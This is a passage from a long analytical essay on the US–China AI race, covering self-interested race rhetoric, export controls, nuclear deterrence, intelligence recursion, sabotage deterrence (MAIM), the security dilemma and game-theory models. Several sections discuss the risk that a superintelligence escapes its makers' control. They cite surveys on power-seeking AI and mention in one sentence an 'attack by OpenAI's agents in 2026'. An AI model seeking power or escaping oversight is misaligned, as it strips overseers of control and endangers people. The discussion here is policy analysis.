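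Some of those warning of a race with China were also seeking government money. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, which made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. According to *The New Yorker*, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch."

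Others wanted export controls. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned about China's progress and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Many of its members were industry insiders. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls in October 2022. Several of the people behind them had worked together at a think tank and in a White House office, including Tarun Chhabra, who later testified for Anthropic.

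Companies that want lighter regulation have also used this story. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website attacking SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." In its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and gave competition with China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

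*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of themes in the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses presented American companies as building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. It calls this "AI nationalism". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the race story as a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them patronage from their own government and possibly from other governments.

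Anthropic and Nvidia both invoke the race but draw opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips, while Nvidia, which makes them, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each favors the policy that suits its business. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

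This evidence shows that companies used the story, but it is much weaker evidence that the story worked. The Pentagon may have hired Palantir because it liked the software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses. The evidence is stronger for export controls, since some of the people who warned about China went on to write the policy.

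A story can also serve the people who tell it and still be true. A man who sells burglar alarms profits from telling you that thieves are working your street, and he may be right. His profit only affects how strongly his warning counts as evidence. Suppose he would give the warning 90% of the time if there were thieves and 80% of the time if there were none. If you thought the chance of thieves was 50% before he warned you, you should think it is about 53% afterward. His warning is very weak evidence of thieves, but it gives you no reason to think the street is safe, which you would have to check with the police.

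There is reason to doubt Altman's story about a Chinese Manhattan Project, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of such a project years later. Altman's need for money explains why he might have told the story even if it was untrue.

People on the other side have interests too. Chinese officials gain if foreigners think they want only peaceful development, and Nvidia gains if Americans stop worrying about chip sales. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research groups that seem to have shaped Biden's China policy. That should make its criticism of the policy slightly more credible, since the article embarrasses its own funder. The accusation also doesn't fit every advocate of an American lead equally well. It fits a company that cites China to escape a safety law much better than it fits Amodei's recent essays, in which he cites China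 while asking Congress to slow Anthropic down.

### How the race argument blocks regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri studies how people use the race as an argument against safety rules. Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums up the attitude behind it as "win first, tidy up later." Governments put off regulating AI because they think the national security benefit of each month of extra speed outweighs any risk the rules would remove.

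Abiri grants that states are competing, leaves aside whether cooperation would be better, and asks whether giving up regulation would make them safer. It would do so only if the lead lasts, rules slow companies down enough to matter, and coming first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys.

The first condition looks doubtful. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of competing models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had far more computing power and attracted almost twelve times as much private investment in AI in 2024. Those figures are nearly two years old, but the lead that Sacks estimated in June 2026 was still only a matter of months, which is a small gain for giving up safety rules. On the second condition, Abiri reports that companies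 often find clear rules easier to work under than uncertainty about their liability. On the third, if a country rushes out dangerous capabilities, its adversaries may have them a few months later.

Abiri's examples of the argument at work include a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose to China. Senator Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Abiri thinks the same attitude has weakened international agreements, because each government fears that limits will bind it more tightly than its rival. At the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments made no firm commitment except to meet again.

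The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports an even stronger claim: Washington leaves competition among its own companies unregulated largely because of the contest with China, so it cannot control those companies without a deal with Beijing. That seems too strong. Congress never enacted the ban on state laws, although the ban's supporters could cite competition with China. And Amodei's proposals of autumn 2026 would regulate American companies before any deal with China exists.

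It is also hard to tell how many minds the argument changes. A senator who dislikes regulation may vote to please donors but cite China because it sounds better, and would have voted the same way without the argument. A survey experiment could help. Researchers would describe the same safety law to randomly chosen groups, mention the race with China to only some of them, and compare their support. This would measure the argument's effect on American voters, but not on anyone in Beijing.

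### Chinese ambitions and American words

Defenders of the race story reply that China's ambitions came first, and that if Americans were reacting to China, they can hardly have invented the contest. China's government announced a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Even Transformer, which is critical of the race story, says that American fears of losing the race date from that year and that American technology and defense circles noticed the plan immediately. In 2018 Xi Jinping, China's leader, told senior officials to seize the high ground in core AI technologies.

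Abiri's evidence partly supports this reply. Abiri finds a narrower Regulation Sacrifice in Beijing, where officials in 2023 dropped a general licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI but kept security reviews and political controls. This is in some tension with Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the race story is almost entirely Western. Both could be partly right, since a government can want to lead in a technology without racing to AGI or trying to dominate anyone. Abiri also concedes that outsiders can see little of Beijing's internal deliberations, so scholars must infer its leaders' intentions from speeches and rule changes.

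China could have had large ambitions of its own in 2017 and still be trying harder now because of what Americans say, so the order of events doesn't settle the matter. Talk of an inevitable race is a self-fulfilling prophecy if that extra effort is enough to turn ordinary competition into a bid for dominance.

This case depends on the original belief being false. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on essays from a Cambridge University project whose contributors think the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. But accuracy matters a great deal here. A rumor may make an insolvent bank close sooner, but it isn't why the bank fails. Likewise, if China was always going to pursue dominance, an American who said so was giving a fair warning.

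The evidence that American rhetoric has changed Chinese decisions is thin. Werner's examples of Chinese retaliation, such as restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, mostly responded to American export controls, not to rhetoric. The most direct evidence about rhetoric comes from Samm Sacks, who was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released the AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The prophecy would fulfill itself this way, with American rhetoric weakening the Chinese who favor restraint. But this is one person's remark at a conference, and it concerns a debate about safety, not a decision to pursue dominance.

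Better evidence would come from inside the Chinese government. Records might show officials citing a particular American statement as their reason for expanding a program, or former advisers might explain which arguments had persuaded their superiors. Without such evidence, researchers could look for jumps in Chinese effort that followed American statements when no new chip controls or technical breakthroughs could explain them.

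The United States has recently loosened its controls to allow some sales of better chips, while the White House still talks about dominance. This offers a rough test of whether the controls or the talk has done more to drive China. If China slowed down, that would suggest the controls had mattered more. If it kept accelerating, the controls would look less important, but the cause could be American talk, China's own ambitions, progress in AI itself, or some combination of these.

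Talk of a race could also contribute to one through American policy, even if no one in Beijing heard it. Fear of losing may have helped to produce the export controls, and the controls may have made China try harder. If so, politicians could not prevent a race just by softening their language while keeping the same policies. Merton drew a similar lesson from bank failures, which became much rarer after the government introduced deposit insurance, because depositors then had a reason to leave their money in the bank even when they heard a rumor.

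## The case that nobody need dominate

How much power a lead in AI would bring depends on facts about technology and war, regardless of how talk of a race affects China. Several writers think those facts count against the claim that some country will dominate. Some expect AI to spread too quickly for any country to keep a decisive advantage. Others think that rivals would attack a country that came close to one, or that the winner would lose control of the AI it had raced to build.

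### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that people who study rising powers pay too much attention to who invents things. The technologies that have shifted economic power most are useful in almost every industry, and a country gains from them mainly by spreading them through its economy. Germany led the world in chemicals, the most scientific industry of the day, in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this to the large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers the United States trained, who brought machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another.

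Electricity shows how slowly a new technology can bring benefits. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but American factories didn't get most of the benefit until the 1920s, after their owners had rebuilt them around small electric motors instead of one big steam engine. By then every industrial country had electricity, and being first had not let any of them dominate the others.

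If AI spreads in the same way, the advantage is a few years of extra growth, and it goes to the country that uses AI best, which may not be the one that developed it first. The comparison is weaker for weapons, because the atomic bomb changed world politics within days of its first use, without spreading through any economy. An AI that could do most mental work might also help with its own adoption, which electric motors could not do. Ding's history is therefore a good reason to doubt that better office software will make a country dominant, but a poor guide to the military effects of superintelligence.

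A leader in AI also tends to help its competitors advance, as the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). Their best example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that this would help, but nobody outside the company knew whether it would repay a large investment. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that they worked. Competitors then shifted their efforts to reasoning models, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months after o1.

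Copying can be more direct. Arbel and Tokson note that the distillation Anthropic complains of involved more than 16 million exchanges with its models. They also expect spies to steal what they can, because AI models sit in the networked data centers of private companies, which are easier targets than a nuclear weapons laboratory.

Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest chips. A few countries have kept these technologies to themselves for decades because they depend on factories, huge investments and practical know-how that nobody can download. This exception matters a lot because the most capable models run on chips made with that process. The American advantage in computing power is therefore much harder to copy than an American idea, which may reach China in four months.

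A country could win the AI race for good only by permanently disabling its competitor. According to Arbel and Tokson, it would have to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it forever, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. Politicians who promise to win the race rarely say they intend to do any of these things.

### Why a country that falls behind could still defend itself

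China has nuclear weapons, so conquering it or threatening it into submission would be extraordinarily dangerous. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains why AI probably won't change that. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of America's population, but no American government can safely invade it. Nor has the United States persuaded North Korea's ruler to give up his bombs, despite having far more money, tanks and warheads. If AI made the United States several times richer, it would only enlarge an advantage that already does little good against North Korea.

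To escape this, AI would have to let its owner either destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, or intercept nearly all of them in flight. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a brilliant AI couldn't give its owner much confidence in the plan. The defender also has many countermeasures, such as building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, and choosing between plans by coin toss so that even a superintelligence couldn't deduce which one it will use. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, China could move its missile submarines to Lake Qinghai.

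A perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough, because a nuclear weapon doesn't have to arrive on a missile. Smugglers bring vast quantities of drugs into the United States, and Fearon sees no reason why a frightened rival couldn't bring in small nuclear devices the same way.

This argument is convincing if advanced AI amounts to a very large team of very good engineers, but less so if it is the superintelligence Aschenbrenner has in mind. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he regards mass mind control as fanciful. He adds that we can't plan for anything if we may imagine any power the laws of physics allow. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses would have been hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare is a real danger.

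Nuclear weapons also protect only the countries that have them and any allies they are willing to fight for. Fearon thinks an early user of advanced AI might be able to seize territory that no nuclear power considers vital, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. Better targeting could help China knock out American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That would be a terrible loss for Taiwan and a serious one for the United States, but it would not let Beijing dictate terms to Washington.

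### How a lead of months could become decisive

People who accept the dominance claim know that America currently leads by only a few months. They argue that the same lead will matter much more once AI does AI research by itself, a process that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call "intelligence recursion" in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

Today AI research depends on people, who need years of training and can't be copied. Once an AI can do all the work, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. The copies develop a better AI, which takes over the research and develops the next one sooner. For this reason Amodei has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*).

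This can happen even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, and the amount of useful work AI can do doubles every *d* months in both countries. The leader's AI can then do 2^(*L*/*d*) times as much as the follower's. With a six-month lead, the results are as follows.

| Time AI takes to double its useful work | Leader's advantage over a rival six months behind |
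|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

In the bottom row, the follower still reaches every milestone six months late, but in the meantime it faces an opponent with 64 times its capability. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes how the leader could use that gap to interfere with its rival's AI projects while it built up an economic, then an industrial and finally a military advantage. If the interference worked, the follower would never catch up.

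Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth would stay so fast for long. So far, each equal improvement in AI has required multiplying the computing power used, and in most fields progress gets harder once the easy discoveries have been made. Even a very fast-thinking AI would be limited by the supply of chips and electricity, since power stations take time to build. If progress levels off, the follower reaches the same plateau six months later, and the factor of 64 between them falls to 1.

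So a lead of months is decisive only if the leader can do something irreversible while its advantage is large. Fearon's chapter gives a reason to doubt that it could. An AI might have a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but somebody still has to build the factories, make the drones and train an army to use them.

Theft might also close the gap. Delaney notes that if the follower can steal the leader's newest model well into this process, it may never fall far behind. But a stolen model needs chips to run on. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, so China could run only about a ninth as many copies of the same artificial researcher. The chip advantage is probably the best reason to think that the American lead could grow.

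### The gap and the pace of research in late 2026

Measurements of the American lead don't agree well. The research organization Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

By another measure, China came much closer to the US during 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts estimated that Chinese models trailed in performance by 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap was about 3% by October, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state. In late November, however, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall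 behind* that Chinese models might slip as much as nine months back under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

The gap between models' test scores can shrink even if the gap in their abilities does not. As the best models approach full marks on a test, the others have to catch up in score, just as two pupils who get 98 and 95 in an easy exam may be far apart in a hard one. Public tests probably also understate the lead, because developers can train on the questions, intentionally or not. *How far behind are open models?* examined results on 17 tests and found that models anyone can download, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones.

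Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Such comparisons can miss models that American companies do not release publicly, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners.

Most of these figures fall between about three and ten months, and they don't show a rapidly growing lead. But a steady gap in months doesn't refute the argument for dominance, because the same lag gives a larger advantage in the table when progress is faster. Evidence about whether AI has sped up research is more important.

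The leading labs give different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own development. In a September essay, Amodei gave this acceleration as a reason to slow down. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

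AI can write most of a lab's code without making the lab much faster. Suppose that programming takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it instantaneous. Deciding which experiments to run and waiting for them to finish still take the other 60%, so the project goes only about 1.7 times as fast. If AI made 95% of the work instantaneous, the project would go 20 times as fast.

So the acceleration could look modest until shortly before it became enormous. Google DeepMind's October report is decent evidence that no runaway lead existed then, but we can infer little from it about 2028. It also doesn't support treating a future runaway lead as certain.

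### Stopping a rival before it wins

*Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that superintelligence could let one state dominate the others, but concludes that the others would therefore try to stop that state. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote the paper with Schmidt and Wang, who had both spent years warning Washington about Chinese AI. They don't recommend racing to build superintelligence. They argue that a government that expected a rival's AI to leave it defenseless would hack the project, sabotage it, or, as a last resort, bomb it. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

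Governments already have the means to sabotage advanced AI projects. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, the most advanced AI needs data centers so large and so hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Most labs have poor security, and their chips come through a fragile supply chain. A company could harden all of this, but that would take time and effort it would rather spend on being first. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments treat fully automated AI research as the point at which sabotage becomes justified.

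Delaney broke the argument into three premises and estimated how likely each was to hold if the ones before it did. China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%). It must then sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months (60%). And the United States must back down instead of risking a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold.

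One reason to doubt the first premise is that influential people in China are skeptical about AGI, so Beijing might not see the danger in time. Critics of the race usually welcome that skepticism. There is also reason to doubt the second premise, because China might fear retaliation or trust itself to catch up. Without a clear line, it would also be hard to choose when to attack, since an American government could add computing power little by little and no single step would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work, and point out that nobody has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

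Nuclear deterrence and sabotage partly substitute for each other. If China's missiles would still protect it from a superintelligent America, as Fearon expects, China has much less reason to risk a war over American data centers. If they would not, it has strong reason to strike early. So a state could dominate its rival only if it found a way around the rival's nuclear weapons and the rival failed to foresee or prevent this. That could happen, but it requires much more than having the best AI.

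Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if companies learned to protect their AI from hackers and saboteurs, governments could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will instead push rivals to accept inspections and enforceable limits. Negotiating such limits is another way to avoid having a dominant state.

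### A race that neither country wins

Even a country that escaped sabotage might gain nothing from building AGI first. The physicist Max Tegmark made this argument against Amodei's entente in 2024, in *The Hopium Wars*, which calls the plan a delusion. In an arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark thinks the competition to build AGI is a "suicide race", in which both countries lose if either one finishes. He argues that this is because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

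Rendall and colleagues argue, in the terms of international relations, that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy between states with a hierarchy. That state would expect to be on top, but a superintelligence outside anyone's control might end up there instead. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. That figure is far too high for a government to ignore, especially after the attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026, though it isn't a forecast of takeover, because an AI might seek power and not get it.

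A government that wanted to dominate China would need extremely powerful AI, a way around China's nuclear weapons, and continued control of its own systems. The powerful AI alone could cause a disaster if its makers couldn't control it. A permanent dictatorship is also less likely than such a disaster, because a dictator would have to keep control of his AI. A country that hurries because it fears Chinese domination may therefore be increasing a fairly likely danger to reduce a less likely one.

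Many people draw the opposite conclusion from the same risk. If someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, and the danger depends on how carefully they do it, then the most careful developer should be first. This is partly why Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead large enough to give up some of it for safety.

An example shows when that reasoning works. Suppose a careful lab would lose control of a superintelligence 10% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time, and each is equally likely to be first. The overall risk is 20%. Now suppose the careful lab races and raises its chance of being first to 80%. If racing had no other effect, the overall risk would fall to 14%. But racing makes both labs hurry. If haste adds more than six percentage points to each lab's risk, the overall risk rises above 20%, even though the careful lab is more likely to win.

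Nobody knows how much haste adds to the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that it could add a great deal, because officials who would risk anything to avoid falling behind might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Export controls avoid only part of this problem, since they may still make the careful lab's rival hurry.

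An American lead also may not put the most careful developer ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. And a careful developer may be able to make its competitors safer without beating them. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so whoever discovers how to control one has a good reason to tell everybody. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But safety methods that are expensive or slow an AI down might not spread so easily, because a lab in a close race could decline to use them.

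Tegmark proposes instead that each country allow only "tool AI", AI that people can control and use for specific goals, under safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. *The Hopium Wars* argues that both the United States and China would adopt such standards out of self-interest. A government that expected AGI to escape would want to stop its own companies from building it, whatever its rival did.

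The argument about a suicide race is very strong for anyone who shares Tegmark's pessimism about control, but it gives little protection against a government that doesn't. A leader who puts the chance of losing control at 90% has no reason to race, while one who puts it at 5% and thinks the prize is world leadership may decide to gamble.

### What a lead is still worth

If a lead brings influence but not dominance, a democracy still has good reasons to want one. Its companies would sell more, and other countries would be more likely to build on its systems and adopt its technical standards. It could repair flaws in its own software before an enemy found them. It might also be better able to help a friendly country without nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson think the race concept is a mistake but still call an American lead worth having. They want the United States to lead by offering AI that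 is more useful and reliable as well as more powerful.

But these are ordinary advantages, and a government can weigh them against other things it wants. The claim then weakens from "a democracy must lead" to "a democracy does better if it leads, as long as it doesn't sacrifice too much to do so". For example, losing a few months of the lead isn't obviously worse than releasing a model before testing it properly. Arbel and Tokson want regulators to weigh such trade-offs as they do for medicines and cars.

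Some of the hoped-for benefits of a democratic lead also shrink if AI spreads quickly. A seven-month lead can't keep repressive tools from Chinese police for long, since they could soon use systems as good as today's American ones. Withholding chips might limit how many people the police could watch at once, but that is a better argument for export controls than for building faster at home.

Someone who still gives dominance a small chance, perhaps 5%, can reasonably want to guard against it. Racing is one way to do that, but a country can also make itself harder to dominate. Fearon recommends making second-strike forces more robust and adding more backups for military communications. He also argues that the United States and its partners could make their conventional missiles in the Pacific much harder to destroy with technology they already have.

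## How seeking a lead can change what a rival does

Few investments in AI are purely defensive. Hiding missile submarines more carefully makes a country harder to dominate without giving it a new way to attack. But if an American model finds flaws in software, engineers can use it to repair their own systems and hackers can use it to break into Chinese ones. The Chinese government cannot tell from outside which use the American government intends, and that uncertainty is enough to start a security dilemma.

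### How safety measures turn into a race

The process has four steps:

1. No higher authority protects the United States from China, so it protects itself. Unsure what China intends, it builds more computing power and limits chip sales to China.
2. Chinese leaders see American power growing but can't see the motive. They know the same systems would be useful in an attack, so they plan for the worst.
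3. They spend more on AI, build their own chips and keep more of the work secret. They regard all this as self-defense.
4. American officials see a large and secretive Chinese program, conclude that China wants to dominate, and build faster.

Both countries end up less safe, although neither set out to dominate the other. Each also has real evidence for its suspicions, because its rival is building something dangerous.

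The standard account of the security dilemma comes from a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. He thought the dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when states could not tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A country that builds tanks worries its neighbors more than one that builds border fortresses, because tanks can be used to invade as well as defend.

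AI is more like the tank. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. It is less clear that AI favors attack over defense. It might help someone invent a biological weapon, but it also helped Firefox's developers repair their browser.

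Some ways of seeking a lead look more threatening than others. Chinese leaders may be unsure what a new American data center is for, while a ban on selling them chips is plainly aimed at them. The export controls that Amodei prefers may therefore make the Chinese government more anxious, even if they make American labs calmer.

### Fear and ambition

Jervis did not think every arms race was a misunderstanding. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, he contrasted two accounts of how conflicts arise. In the "spiral model", each side arms out of fear, and its weapons frighten the other. In the "deterrence model", one side is ambitious, and the danger is that it will decide its opponent is too weak or timid to resist.

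These accounts lead to opposite advice. If a rival is acting out of fear, restraint reassures it and an arms buildup provokes it. If the rival is ambitious, restraint tempts it, while a buildup may stop it. The two kinds of rival are hard to tell apart because both build weapons and call it self-defense.

If China is mainly afraid, it is pursuing advanced AI because the United States is, and seeking a lead makes things worse. If China is ambitious but cautious, it will press on if the United States holds back, but a strong American effort might persuade Beijing to give up. The independence claim is true only if China would press on whether or not the United States seeks a lead. A real government probably contains people of all three kinds, and American actions may affect which of them win arguments.

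The inevitability premise can make fear lead to the same behavior as ambition. A government that is certain somebody will dominate will think it can be safe only by dominating. If Chinese leaders believed this, they might try to dominate the United States out of fear, with no wish to rule anyone. Advocates of an American lead already reason this way about their own country. Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that these advocates present the American effort as a way to stop an adversary from winning first, not as a pursuit of hegemony. Chinese leaders could presumably reason the same way.

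### Two games that end in the same race

Two simple games make the disagreement precise. In both, the United States and China choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. Each country ranks the results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and each cell lists the American ranking first.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would most like to race alone.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
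|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the United States holds back, China gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the United States races, China gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. China therefore races whatever the United States does. The same reasoning applies to the United States, so both end up with 2 when they could both have had 3.

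In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each country likes mutual restraint best.

| Assurance game | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

China would still race if the United States raced, because 2 is better than 1. But if it was confident that the United States would hold back, it would hold back too, because 4 is better than 3.

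"If we don't, they will" is true in the prisoner's dilemma and false in the assurance game. People who use it as a reason to race are assuming that China has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, or that it would prefer a race even to mutual restraint. One country with either set of preferences is enough to cause a race. If China had the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and the United States had those of the assurance game, China would race and the United States would have to race too, even though it would prefer that both hold back.

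A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Both sides racing is an equilibrium in both games, since a country that stopped by itself would fall from 2 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma it is the only equilibrium, but in the assurance game both sides holding back is also an equilibrium. So someone who sees two countries racing can't tell which game they are playing. They may be racing because each wants to win, or because each wrongly thinks the other does.

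### What decides which game it is

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how dangerous the technology must be to turn one game into the other. Let *W* be how good winning would be and *D* how bad a catastrophe would be, both compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. A country would rather nobody built it than build it alone if the chance of catastrophe is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, and 10% if it would be nine times as bad.

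This formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because the two games differ in whether a country prefers building alone to nobody building. Leaders act on the figures they believe, so a president who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% may prefer to build even if the true figure is much higher.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is an assurance game, starting from the assumptions of people who want to race. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, behave rationally and care above all about survival. These assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. A rival might go to war to stop the winner, or the winner might lose control of a system that could defeat any army. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their fellow citizens,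 so an American victory could end American democracy.

The argument depends heavily on its assumption about survival, because a government that cares above all about survival is fearful in Jervis's sense. This makes the argument a strong reply to people who say that both countries are racing for their own safety, but a much weaker reply to people who think that Chinese leaders want to rule the world and would accept some risk to do it.

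Even a country that cares only about survival might decide to race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers losing control and China building superintelligence equally bad, so it builds. But the 20% can change, and if an agreement could lower it to 5%, the same government would do better to hold back.

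Such an agreement would not need perfect inspections. Katzke and Futerman illustrate an assurance game in which both countries get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. If one country thinks the other will hold back with probability *c*, holding back is worth 10*c* and racing is worth 2*c* + (1 − *c*), so holding back is better if *c* is more than about 11%. If the rankings in the earlier assurance table were actual payoffs, *c* would have to be more than 50%. A country needs less trust in the other as a race looks worse compared with mutual restraint.

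Inspections can also reveal military secrets, which is a common reason arms control fails. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence could avoid much of this problem, because developing superintelligence would require huge data centers that are visible to satellites. That is plausible if superintelligence needs far more computing power than ordinary AI. But satellite images don't show what a data center is computing, and a country could build one for ordinary business and later use it to develop superintelligence.

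Some models leave out the possibility of restraint. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI and lets governments choose only between a normal pace and an accelerated one. It finds that governments accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the risks, and that cooperation becomes more stable when it doesn't. The model is useful for thinking about speed, but it can't show that AGI is inevitable, because it assumes so from the start. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding the dangers of misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

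### How sure a democracy would have to be

A democracy can't be certain whether its rival would race even if the democracy didn't seek a lead, so it needs to know how likely that must be for seeking a lead to make sense. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose a democracy values its own dominance at 60, an authoritarian state's dominance at 0, and a world with no dominant state at 80. It would prefer that no state dominate, but if one must, it would much rather be that state, which is the attitude of someone who sincerely says "better us than them."

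If the democracy seeks a lead, a contest for dominance follows, and the democracy wins 80% of the time. Winning is worth 60 and losing is worth 0, so the expected value of seeking a lead is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 48.

If the democracy holds back, the rival contests anyway with probability *r*, the quantity called *q* earlier. The democracy then wins only 20% of the time, so a contest is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12. If the rival doesn't contest, nobody dominates, which is worth 80. Holding back is therefore worth 12*r* + 80(1 − *r*), or 80 − 68*r*. Seeking a lead is better only if *r* is more than about 0.47, so this democracy should hold back even if there is a 40% chance that the rival would contest anyway.

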